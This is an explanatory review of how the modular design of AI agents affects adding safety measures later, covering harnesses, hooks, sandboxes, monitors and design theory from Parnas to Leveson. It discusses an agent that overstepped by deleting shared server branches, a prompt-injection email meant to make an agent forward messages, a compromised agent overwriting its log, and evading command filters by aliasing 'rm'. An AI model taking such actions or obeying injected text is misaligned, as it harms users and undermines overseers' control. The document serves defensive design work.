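# How modular design of deployed AI agents affects adding safety methods later

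## The parts of an AI agent and the places where a safeguard can be added

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. The tools are ordinary computer functions, such as a command line, a web browser, an email account or a company database. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent asked to fix a bug will read files, edit some of them, run the tests, read the results and try again, often with nobody watching each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 24 of which had come out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

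Researchers continue to develop safety methods while agents are in use, such as better ways to detect a hijacked agent or to keep an agent from deleting the wrong thing. Developers then have to fit these methods to systems that already have users and stored data. A safeguard is any mechanism that restricts, checks, records or stops what an agent does, and a retrofit is the addition of a safety method to an agent system already built or in use. The difficulty of a retrofit depends partly on the method and partly on how the developers divided the agent into parts, because the new piece needs somewhere to attach.

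### One request, from message to command

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps its state. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for programming agents, and found that they range from about 100 lines to around a million. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) separates the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and from the platform (the commercial channel that delivers it).

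Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example of these parts at work in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The example is adapted from an internal log of agents that overstepped. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and copies may exist both on the programmer's own machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

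Such a request first becomes part of a longer text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this step in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may access, standing instructions from the user's files and the name of the working folder, and then appends the user's message. It also adds memory at this point, meaning notes and summaries it saved earlier. A safeguard here can filter the text, add a warning or leave a tool off the list. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) argues for leaving tools out rather than checking permissions later, because a model cannot call a tool it has no description of. This works better for narrow tools than for a command line, since the same tool that runs the tests can also delete a branch.

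The harness sends the assembled text to the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers. The model produces a chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer or action, and then either a reply to the user or a tool call. In the branch case, a safeguard that reads the reasoning might find where "old branches" turned into "old branches on the server". Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how reliably an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought and actions. However, a safeguard may not have access to the full chain of thought. In Codex, as Bolin shows, the harness receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Another company building on the same service could check only the summary.

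A tool call is only text until the harness acts on it, so this is a natural point to stop a mistake. Many harnesses have a hook here that lets added code read, change or stop the call. The code may apply fixed rules, ask the user, or call a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs or actions into categories such as allow and block. Some classifiers are small models trained only for this job, and others are general language models given written criteria. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers a mode with a classifier of the second kind, whose criteria call for blocking the branch deletion.

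If the call passes, the command runs, ideally in a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. Deleting a branch on a shared server also requires a network connection and a credential, here an access token for the repository. A safeguard can block the connection or supply a token that doesn't permit deletion. The server's owner can also refuse the deletion, whatever the agent sends.

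The command's output then goes back into the model's input, and the loop repeats. This step is the main route for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads are meant to redirect it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an email containing instructions for an agent searching the inbox to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The attack can work because the model receives the user's words and the email's in the same stream of text. A safeguard at the tool result can scan for such instructions before the model reads them. It can also attach provenance, a record of where data came from and whether the source is trusted. Without provenance, a later check may be unable to distinguish an item name the agent found in a query from one it made up.

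The harness also records what happened in a log. A monitor is a system that reads an agent's log, during or after the work, and flags or stops misbehaviour. It can read a whole session and see the listing, the pattern and the deletion together, but if it runs only afterwards, the branches are already gone. The log also needs protection from tampering. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and found its log in an ordinary folder where a compromised agent could overwrite the entries.

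The lowest layer of the agent is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A developer can retrain the model so that it is less likely to produce the dangerous command. Anthropic, for instance, puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing to ask.

### Who can reach each place

To add a safeguard, someone must have both a reason to add it and access to the right part of the agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes model developers, platform providers, system providers, tool providers, deployers and end users. Four roles cover most retrofits: the model developer, the product maker who supplies the harness, the customer who deploys the agent, and the tool owner.

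| Place | What a safeguard can do there | Who can fit one |
|---|---|---|
| Model input | Filter text, add warnings, withhold tools | Product maker; customer, through settings and instruction files |
| Chain of thought | Look for signs of a bad plan before any action | Model developer; product maker, as far as the developer passes the text on |
| Proposed action | Block it, change it, ask the user | Product maker; customer, if the harness has hooks |
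| Tool result | Scan for injected instructions, attach provenance | Product maker; tool owner |
| Network traffic and credentials | Close connections, narrow what a token permits | Whoever runs the sandbox; tool owner at the far end |
| Stored record | Find patterns across a session, support an investigation | Product maker; customer, if the product exports its logs |
| Model weights | Change the behaviour itself | Model developer; with open weights, anyone able to retrain them |

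One company may fill several roles. Anthropic and OpenAI develop models and also sell agents that run on them, so they can work on nearly every row, which most product makers cannot do. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied depend on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A safety method that requires retraining therefore reaches most products only when one of three developers adopts it. The advantage of this concentration is that one change to a model reaches every product that runs on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that for risks such as the disclosure of sensitive training data, fixing the model is more reliable than overlapping fixes by each product maker.

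The model developer's safeguards also have limits. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes covers only the command-line tool that OpenAI supplies. Tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking agents to outside services, have to enforce their own restrictions.

Customers who want to add safeguards depend on the access the product maker provides. Liu regards hooks as the main way for institutions to attach their own policies to an agent, because hooks let them add auditing, redaction or a second person's approval without modifying the core. Without hooks, a customer has to ask the vendor for the safeguard or put controls on the agent's network and accounts. IMDA advises organisations to request logs of tool calls and narrowly scoped keys from outside suppliers, and to restrict what the agent does if the supplier can't provide them. Customers will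 often struggle to find out what a product offers. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

### Modular and integral design

A module is a part that engineers can change or replace without changing the others, as long as its interface stays the same. The interface is the agreed form in which two parts exchange data and requests. A modular design has few dependencies between parts, while in an integral design, changing one part forces changes in others. Real systems fall between the two. For example, an agent may have a sandbox that engineers can replace on its own and a memory that they can't change without changing other parts.

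Anthropic has built the same service with its parts together and with them separated. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version put the harness, the session record and the workspace into a single container, a packaged environment that runs as one unit. This let the agent edit files directly and meant engineers didn't have to design boundaries between services. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this arrangement as common. But the code that the model wrote ran beside the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic could have narrowed what each credential allowed, but it judged that this would rely on an assumption about what a model cannot do with a limited credential, and that the assumption would become less safe as models improve.

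The second version separates the three parts. The harness sends the sandbox a name and an input and gets back a string of text, and it works the same way whatever handles the request. Credentials for outside services stay in a vault that the sandbox cannot reach. The system uses the access token for a code repository while setting up the sandbox, and the agent can then send and fetch changes without handling it.

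This protects the token from theft. It would not by itself have saved the branches, because an agent can still delete branches on the server through a working connection. Preventing that mistake calls for a check on the proposed action or a rule on the server. The new interface also uses a plain string, which has no separate field for provenance, so a future safeguard that relies on provenance may need changes on both sides of the boundary. The case is only suggestive evidence about retrofits, because Anthropic reports that the median wait for the model's first output fell by roughly 60% but gives no figure for how much easier the next safeguard became to add.

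### Four costs of a retrofit

The most visible burden is engineering work, for which Barbaste and colleagues provide a rough comparison. Pi, a small open-source harness, has a hook that passes each tool call to added code. Its example permission check, which looks for dangerous commands and asks the user to confirm them, takes about 80 lines, while built-in sandboxes like those in Codex take many thousands. The two are far from equivalent, since the check uses a list of patterns and can miss a dangerous command in unfamiliar wording, while a sandbox limits the damage regardless. Still, a good part of the difference in code length comes from the hook, which already gave the check a place to attach.

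Once added, a safeguard takes time, computing and human attention on every task. Ge built a prototype with a sandbox, a language model that judges each proposed call, restricted permissions between agents, and a protected log. These safeguards delayed each call by a median of about 980 milliseconds, all but 18 of them due to the judge. At that rate, an agent that makes a hundred checked calls would spend over a minute and a half waiting.

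Safeguards also make an agent less useful when they block harmless actions. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a safeguard wrongly blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it wrongly lets through. Lowering one usually raises the other. In Ge's tests, the best-balanced judge that runs on a user's own machine caught 98% of malicious calls and blocked roughly 10 to 20% of harmless ones. Using two judges in sequence cut the false-positive rate to between 1.9 and 6.7%, but caught only about 92% of malicious calls. Attacks are rarer in practice than in a test set, so a larger share of blocks are mistakes. Ge calculates that if one call in a hundred were malicious, fewer than a quarter of the blocks from even the best local judge would be correct.

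A safeguard can also make an agent less useful without blocking anything. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 programming tasks with the model held fixed. Results were stable when the security and extension components changed. Declines were more often associated with changes to the parts that manage the model's input and connect to the model than with changes elsewhere. The study covers a single harness, and each release bundled many changes, so it shows only an association. Still, it suggests that a check on a tool call is less likely to reduce usefulness than a safeguard that rewrites what the model reads.

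Finally, users lack the protection of a better safety method from the time it appears until it works in the systems they use. The harness has a clear advantage over the weights here because it can be updated sooner. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week across five harness projects, and no developer retrains a model nearly that often. A new release does not always protect users, though. When Ge examined OpenClaw, it had a sandbox, but users had to switch it on. Its rules of conduct were in a text file that the harness copied into the model's input. Such a rule takes minutes to add, but a well-made prompt injection can override it.

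No single kind of evidence measures all four costs. Design theory and studies of older software explain why a change in one part spreads to others, but they are based on systems without a component like a language model, whose behaviour can shift with any change in its input. Controlled experiments can hold the model fixed, add a check and count the attacks stopped and the tasks lost, but they reveal little about how much work it takes to fit that check to a product with customers. Release notes and source code show what product makers added and when, but seldom what they tried and abandoned. Only AI laboratories can collect figures from real use of their own agents, and they choose which ones to publish. The history of the Model Context Protocol is a single case, but unlike the other records, it can show how long a safety change takes when many independent parties have to adopt it.

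## What design theory and older software studies predict about later changes

Programmers had to deal with late changes to software decades before language model agents existed, and much of what they learned concerns where to draw the boundaries between parts. These lessons apply fairly directly to an agent's harness, which is ordinary software, but less well to the model inside it.

### Hiding a decision behind an interface

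In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. The program takes lines of text, produces every version of each line that results from repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, so it doesn't need modules, but Parnas treated it as if it were a large project.

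One design follows the flowchart. An input module reads the lines into memory, a shifter makes a table of the shifted versions, a sorter puts the table in order and an output module prints it, while a control module runs them in sequence. Nearly all of these modules depend on how the text is stored in memory. In the other design, each module hides a decision from the rest. Only a line-storage module depends on how the text is stored, and the other modules call one of its functions to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 7. The two finished programs could be identical when they run, but the designs differ in how much the programmer of each part has to know about the other parts. Parnas showed the consequences by going through five likely changes.

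| Change | Parts affected in the flowchart design | Parts affected when modules hide decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A new input format | Input | Input |
| Keeping some lines outside main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing the characters differently | Every module | Line storage |
| Computing shifted lines on demand, without a stored index | Shifter, sorter, output | Shifter |
| Sorting gradually instead of all at once | Sorter, output | Sorter |

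Parnas advised starting with a list of design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then designing each module to hide one of them, an approach known as information hiding. The order of the program's steps is a poor guide to where the module boundaries should go.

This is awkward for agents, because they are usually described as a flowchart: build the input, call the model, run the tool, record the result. Anthropic's redesigned service, for example, returns a tool's output as a plain string. If the harness, the log and the monitor all rely on that format, adding a field for provenance means changing all three. Under Parnas's approach, one module would manage the record, and the other parts would call functions that return an item's text or its source. The source function could return "unknown" for years, with almost no extra work, until a safety method needed it. The model would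 still be an exception because it has to read the text itself, so any mark of provenance meant for the model changes its input.

Parnas found a mistake in the better of his two designs. The shifter's interface specified an order for the shifted lines that no other module needed, which ruled out a later version that would produce them already sorted. An interface can therefore block a change by specifying too much. He also warned that frequent calls between modules could slow a program down. That matters less for a harness, because a function call takes a tiny fraction of the time a model needs to respond.

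The comparison is an argument from one example. Parnas chose the five changes himself and did not measure anyone's effort. His method also protects only against the kinds of change the designer anticipated. Agent designers can't know which safety methods will be invented, but they can list what such methods will probably need, such as the source of a piece of data, a chance to stop an action before it runs, or a complete record of the session.

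### Modules as options

Parnas gave a rule for drawing boundaries but no way to tell whether a boundary's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark proposed one in *Design Rules* (2000). They treated a module as an option in the financial sense, a right without an obligation. Engineers can try a new version of a module and adopt it only if it is better. With an integral design, they have to accept or reject a new version of the whole system.

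Their main historical case was IBM's System/360, a family of 1960s computers with standard connections between parts. Other firms could use these connections to attach their own devices without IBM's permission, much as a customer can use a hook to attach a check that the agent's vendor never planned.

For a single module, Baldwin and Clark's net option value (NOV) is:

NOV = σ · √n · Q(k) − C(n) · k − Z

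The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the size of the module, measured by the number of design tasks in it.
- σ (sigma) is the module's technical potential, or how widely the value of a redesign can vary. The standard deviation of one redesign's value is σ√n.
- k is the number of alternative redesigns that engineers try. They choose the k that makes NOV largest.
- Q(k) is the expected best result of k attempts, which *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* treats as the core of any such valuation. In this formula, each attempt is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a best result below zero counts as zero because the old part stays in place. Q(1) is about 0.40 and Q(2) about 0.68.
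- C(n) is the cost of one redesign of a module of size n.
- Z is the visibility cost, the cost of changing other modules that depend on this one.

In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) approximate a system's option value as the sum of its modules' net option values minus the cost of creating the modular architecture.

In the simplest case, engineers redesign each module once. Suppose that redesigning an entire integral system changes its value by an amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of $100,000. Half of the time the result is worse and the engineers discard it, so one attempt gains an average of 0.4 × $100,000, or $40,000. If they first split the system into four equal modules, each module has a quarter of the variance and therefore half of the standard deviation, $50,000. Redesigning each module once then gains an average of 0.4 × $50,000, or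 $20,000, per module, for a total of $80,000.

If a system of N tasks is split into j equal modules, their option values sum to j × 0.4 × σ√(N/j) = √j × 0.4 × σ√N. Splitting multiplies the option value by the square root of j, so four modules double it and nine triple it, before subtracting the cost of setting interfaces and testing the parts together. If four small redesigns cost as much as one large one, the split in the example is worthwhile only if interfaces and testing cost less than $40,000.

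According to Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, the model assumes that module values are normally distributed with variance proportional to the number of tasks, that module outcomes are uncorrelated, and that splitting the system does not change the distribution of its total value. They consider some of these assumptions unrealistic, particularly because the values of real modules are correlated. If the modules are perfectly correlated with one another and with the system, and carry the same risk, splitting gains nothing unless it also makes the parts cheaper or more valuable. Even moderate correlation removes much of the benefit. If the total variance is unchanged and the correlation between any two modules is 0.5, splitting the system into four modules multiplies the option value by about 1.26 instead of 2.

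An agent's parts are probably correlated in this way because they all have to work with the same model. A new model that writes commands in an unfamiliar style could disrupt the classifier, the monitor and the code that summarises old messages at the same time.

Baldwin gives the example of a computer with four components, each with an even chance that its new design will be $20 better or $20 worse than the old one. If two turn out better and two worse, an integral computer gains nothing, because its new design must be accepted or rejected as a whole. A modular computer gains $40, because its designers can keep the two improvements and leave the other two components as they were. Averaged over all sixteen combinations, the gain is $40 for the modular computer and $15 for the integral one. Baldwin also warns that when designers don't yet understand how the parts of a new kind of system depend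 on one another, splitting it too early can cause delays and even make the whole system fail. Agents are a new kind of system, and their developers are still finding such dependencies.

People who tried to use the formula struggled to estimate σ. Financial analysts estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but most designs have no price history. The formula is better for showing which conditions favour splitting than for working out whether a particular company should do it.

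The freedom to replace a safeguard is worth less when the tests for it are poor. In the option model, greater uncertainty is an advantage because engineers keep the good results and discard the bad ones. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* therefore lists among its conditions that people must be able to rank the outcomes afterwards. Engineers can rank outcomes by speed or price. They can also compare a new prompt-injection filter with the old one on known attacks, but the attacks that matter most may not have been written yet. A team could swap in a filter that scores better in tests but works worse in use, and learn of it only after some harm.

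### Leaving room for a part that does not exist yet

Many retrofits add something new rather than replace an existing part. *Valuing modularity as a real option* (Gamba and Fusari, 2009) values several kinds of change that Baldwin and Clark had described, including two that closely resemble retrofits.

Adding a module without changing the existing design rules, the interfaces and conventions that every module must obey, is called augmenting. The payoff is the module's value minus its cost, or zero if engineers decide not to add it. Pi's permission check, which attached to an existing hook, is an example.

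Excluding means releasing a minimal system first but writing the design rules for the complete one at the start. Gamba and Fusari's example is an electricity company that builds one small power plant, with a network connection designed to take more units later. The company pays for the larger design whether or not it ever expands, but it can wait to see how the price of electricity moves before deciding. A developer who puts an unused hook in front of every tool call is making a similar bet. The hook is worth adding if the expected gain from later safeguards is greater than the cost of designing and maintaining it, which is probably not the case for a prototype that its makers will throw away in a month.

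A part is also harder to change when more of the other parts depend on it. Gamba and Fusari compare a computer's graphics card, which an owner can replace on its own, with its processor, which often needs a new motherboard too. They expect more redesign in the parts that few others depend on. In an agent, the sandbox can be like the graphics card if the harness sends it only a name and an input, while the message format is more like the processor. If the same holds for safety work, developers will often improve sandboxes and command checks but put off methods such as provenance that require changing the message format, even where those methods would protect users better.

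The visibility cost Z may understate the problem. In *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, Cai and Sullivan point out that Baldwin and Clark's model leaves out indirect effects, where a change in one part forces a change in a second, which forces a change in a third. They wrote a program that works out dependencies from a logical description of a design, and tested it on Parnas's index program. They and others had already mapped that program's dependencies by hand, and Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001) had used the map in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* to show that the options model agrees with Parnas's conclusions. The computed map revealed oversights in the handmade one. If specialists can miss dependencies in a program that takes two weeks to write, the developers of a harness with hundreds of thousands of lines will almost certainly miss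 some.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how the parts interact. It therefore can't be found by adding up the values of individual modules, as speed or features can, and an accident can happen while every part meets its specification. Leveson's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected. The software was specified to treat a signal from the legs as a sign of landing, so it probably shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

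The agent that tried to delete branches on a shared server fits this pattern. The harness received a valid tool call, the connection was permitted, and the credential allowed deletion. Each part could have passed its own tests. Researchers have since built an example in which several agents are each secure alone but form an insecure system together.

Leveson's argument implies that a retrofitted safeguard's test results don't automatically carry over from one agent to another. A command filter that is adequate in a sandbox with no network connection may be dangerously weak when the same command reaches a customer database. Engineers have to start from the harm they want to prevent, work out what each part must do to prevent it, and repeat at least some of that work when a part changes. This removes one of the main attractions of modules, the freedom to change one part without thinking about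 the rest.

One approach is to write down what each part needs from the others. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose building agents from layers with explicit contracts. Each contract specifies an assumption about what the layer receives, a guarantee about what it delivers, and the probability that the guarantee holds. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

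The example is a care robot with a language model as its planner. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The user layer checks the plan before the robot has sensed its surroundings. It rejects a plan that omits the water or sends the robot through a bathroom with its camera on. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot's makers have certified it for the current conditions, and how much freedom it should have in them. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor. The functional layer controls the robot's movement as it drives.

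Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could do all of this, because the necessary information arrives at different times. A check on the plan cannot know that Room 15 will be closed, and by the time the robot is moving it is too late to ask whether the plan was a good one. The layers also allow a calculation for the system as a whole. Write U, O and F for the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The chain rule of probability gives:

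P(U, O and F) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

If engineers know only the separate probabilities that the three guarantees hold, the probability that all three hold is still at least the sum of those probabilities minus 2. Three guarantees that each hold 99% of the time therefore hold together at least 97% of the time, however their failures are related. At 90% each, the bound falls to 70%, and at 60% each it is below zero and gives no information. Even at 97% per task, an agent would complete a hundred tasks without a violation only about 5% of the time if the tasks were independent.

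Contracts address part of Leveson's objection. On the Mars Polar Lander, a written assumption that the legs signal only after touchdown would have conflicted with what engineers knew about the legs, and comparing the two could have exposed the fault. Contracts also help with later changes, because engineers who replace a layer know which guarantee the new one has to meet. But the calculation covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, and many of the accidents Leveson describes come from interactions that nobody thought to specify. The probabilities are also hard to obtain. The open problems Bensalem and colleagues list include estimating them from records in which one step influences the next, keeping them valid as conditions drift, and extending the method to several agents. Replacing the model could also invalidate estimates made with the old one.

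The number of layers is less certain than the paper's title suggests. A robot has speed and position to control during an action, but a coding agent deletes a branch in an instant, which leaves nothing comparable to control. The more general point about timing still applies. The harness can compare a plan with the user's request before anything runs, but it may not be clear whether "old branches" includes a colleague's work until the agent has listed them.

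### Checks that an agent cannot get around

Computer security has its own tradition of protecting a whole system through one of its parts. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or devices against a list of what that program may do. The monitor must run on every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

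Agents often fail the first condition because they have several routes to the outside world. In Codex, for example, a check on the command line alone would not cover the tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol. Modular design can make a retrofit harder here, since every new connection between parts is another path that a check may have to cover. A single gateway for all tool calls solves the problem if no tool can bypass it.

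Such a gateway is an example of what Gamba and Fusari call inversion, which means moving a function that several modules share into one module above them. Their example is two merged carmakers that set up one production line for car frames. The merged company saves money but can no longer improve each brand's frame separately. With a gateway, developers write and test a new rule only once, but all the tools then depend on the gateway's interface, and a rule that suits a database may not suit a browser.

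OpenClaw's log failed the condition about tampering because the agent could overwrite it. Moving the log to a separate process with its own permissions would fix this. The change is small if the rest of the agent writes to the log through one function, but larger if many parts open the file directly.

Of Anderson's conditions, small size is the hardest to reconcile with current practice. People can read Pi's permission check in an afternoon. A language model used as a judge recognises many more dangerous commands, but nobody can analyse it completely. Anderson's conditions ensure that a system enforces a rule, whether or not the rule is a good one. They suit limits that engineers can state exactly, such as a credential that doesn't permit deletion. A judge can help with cases those limits don't cover, but it offers less assurance and shouldn't be the only barrier to an irreversible action.

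### Choosing before the need is known

All of these methods require developers to decide something early. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this is hard. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. For example, he recalled that in the early days of the motor car, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

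Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve this problem, so he advised people to choose technologies and policies that they can correct later. Under ignorance, a good choice is one whose errors show up soon and are easy to reverse. If a rule works about equally well in an agent's harness as it does trained into the model, this favours putting it in the harness, because developers can withdraw it in the next release.

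Information hiding serves the same purpose, since a decision hidden inside one module is easy to reverse. But changing the module's interface breaks customers' work once they have written hooks against it and stored months of sessions in its format. Modular design makes each module's internals easier to change partly by making its interface harder to change. Baldwin's warning about splitting a system too early therefore matters here. If a team publishes its interfaces before it knows what safety methods will need, it may have no place to add the next safeguard, even if many of the agent's parts are replaceable.

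A team can reduce this risk by keeping an interface private while the team is still learning, or by giving messages a version number and room for optional fields. But a developer who puts off every hard-to-reverse safeguard leaves current users exposed. A sensible comparison between adding a safeguard now and waiting counts all the drawbacks of each over both periods, including the harm that happens in the meantime.

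### What researchers have measured

Cai and Sullivan began their work after talking to two software engineers at a small company who believed that their product's structure slowed down every new feature. The engineers asked for time to reorganise the product, but their managers refused because a pause would interrupt the company's income and nobody could show what the new structure would be worth. Developers who want to reorganise an agent to help with future safeguards face a similar problem, and it is harder for them because the benefit may be that an accident does not happen.

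*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) measures dependencies in software by propagation cost. This is the share of a system's parts that a change in one part could reach on average, directly or through other parts.

Suppose, for example, that a harness has four parts. The tool runner depends on the model connector, which depends on the input builder, and the log depends on the tool runner. In the matrix below, a 1 means that a change in the part named at the top could reach the part named on the left. Each part counts as reaching itself.

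| | Input builder | Model connector | Tool runner | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input builder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model connector | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool runner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The chain has only three direct dependencies, but the matrix has ten 1s in its sixteen cells, so the propagation cost is 10/16, or 62.5%. If the model connector, the tool runner and the log each depended only on the input builder, there would still be three direct dependencies, but the matrix would have seven 1s and the propagation cost would fall to about 44%. The difference comes entirely from the indirect effects that Cai and Sullivan found missing from the options model.

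MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin applied the measure to source files of the Linux operating system and the Mozilla web browser. When Netscape released Mozilla's code to the public in 1998, the browser's propagation cost was about 17%, compared with 5 to 6% for a version of Linux of similar size. Developers reorganised Mozilla later that year, partly to make it easier for outsiders to contribute, and the figure fell below 3%. A determined team can therefore make an integral design more modular within months. However, the measure shows where changes could spread but not how much work they take, so a low figure doesn't prove that the next safeguard will be easy to add.

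MacCormack and colleagues traced calls from one source file to functions in another. This method would miss some of the most important dependencies in an agent. A memory module and a safety instruction may have no such calls between them and still affect each other, because both add text to the same model input. For example, a longer memory can change how the model responds to the instruction.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), written before language-model agents existed, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described a problem they called entanglement. A machine-learning model mixes its inputs, so changing one input can alter the weight the model gives to all the others after retraining. They summed this up as "changing anything changes everything." They also warned about correction cascades, in which engineers leave a model as it is and train a second one to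 correct its errors. The second model then depends on the particular errors of the first, so improving the first can make the combined system worse.

A classifier that checks an agent's actions can form such a cascade. If engineers set its threshold using one model's mistakes, a better model that makes different mistakes may get past it more often. Sculley and colleagues reported engineering experience, not a controlled comparison, and had no figures for how often this happens. Qwen Code's releases suggest that a separate check on tool calls is less entangled than new text in the model's input, but that advantage may last only until somebody replaces the model.

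Many engineers also believe that a change costs far more the later it is made. Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) helped spread the claim that, in large projects, fixing a requirements error after delivery costs 100 times as much as fixing it early. The claimed increase was much smaller for small projects. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies et al., 2017) tested the broader belief with data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, and found that fixing a problem in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than fixing it soon after it arose.

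The finding suggests that a fix doesn't necessarily take a lot of work just because it is made late. This agrees with Parnas's view that the number of parts that depend on a decision matters more than the decision's age. The finding doesn't show that late changes are always easy, though. The teams followed a disciplined process in which they recorded their time closely, and other teams may do worse. The study also compared phases of development, which is different from changing a product that customers already rely on.

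Neither set of figures measures the cost of retrofitting safety to an agent. Boehm and Menzies studied fault repairs, where programmers know what the software should have done. A retrofit usually adds a function that nobody specified, and it continues to cause delays and wrongly block actions long after the programming is finished. A claim that adding safety later costs ten or a hundred times as much would therefore need evidence from a study of retrofits, rather than from research on late bug fixes.

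## Experiments that add checks around an unchanged model

Most companies that sell or run agents cannot retrain the model inside them, but they can change the software around it. Researchers have tested several such changes without altering the model's weights. Some are small and attach to an existing hook. Others replace the harness's main loop, which can give stronger protection but is much harder to do in a product already in use.

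### Rules that run before each action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing safety rules. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and an enforcement. In a rule about payments, for example, the trigger is any transfer of money, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is a request for the user's confirmation. If a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, the payment goes through at once if the agent picks the user's son, but waits for confirmation if it picks a new colleague with the same name. A rule can also stop the agent, run an action chosen in advance, or tell the model which rule it broke and let it try something else.

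Wang and colleagues built their rule-checking code for LangChain, a popular framework for writing agents. The code intercepts the LangChain function that runs the agent's loop before an action, after the result comes back and when the agent finishes, leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. In AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, a developer would attach the code to a different function. In the self-driving system Apollo, the rules become instructions to the part that plans the car's movement. The same rule format can serve many agents, but each framework needs its own connection. The rules' conditions also need data. For example, software can check whether Bob is family only if it has access to a list of relatives.

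In the main test, a programming agent received 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds and tried to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these attempts. They flagged nothing for two of the 25 kinds, because the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. They flagged 91% of the attempts for the other 23 kinds. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. The rules also stopped an agent controlling a robot arm from carrying out any of the hazardous instructions, after it had carried out 79% of those in the worst category without them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a condition took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for a typical run of the programming agent.

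Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks that the test contained, so the results show that rules can express known dangers but are little evidence about new ones. A second experiment gives better evidence about new dangers. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and its rules flagged 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some rules were too narrow and protected the configuration files named in the examples but not similar files beside them. Others were too broad, such as one meant to prevent spills that banned the robot from pouring anything, including water onto a houseplant.

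Rules that match text are also easy to get around. A simple pattern will miss a command that deletes every file if the command first stores the word "rm" under another name. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) rewrites each command into plainer forms before applying 170 rules. It also looks for dangerous sequences of steps that might each be harmless alone, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it to a website. It needs a harness that presents every tool call as a structured record before the call runs. The control layer for cloud systems in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) has a similar requirement, because its guarantees hold only if every change passes through it. That layer adds a median of 12.4 milliseconds, so for checks like these, making sure that every action is checked is a bigger obstacle than speed.

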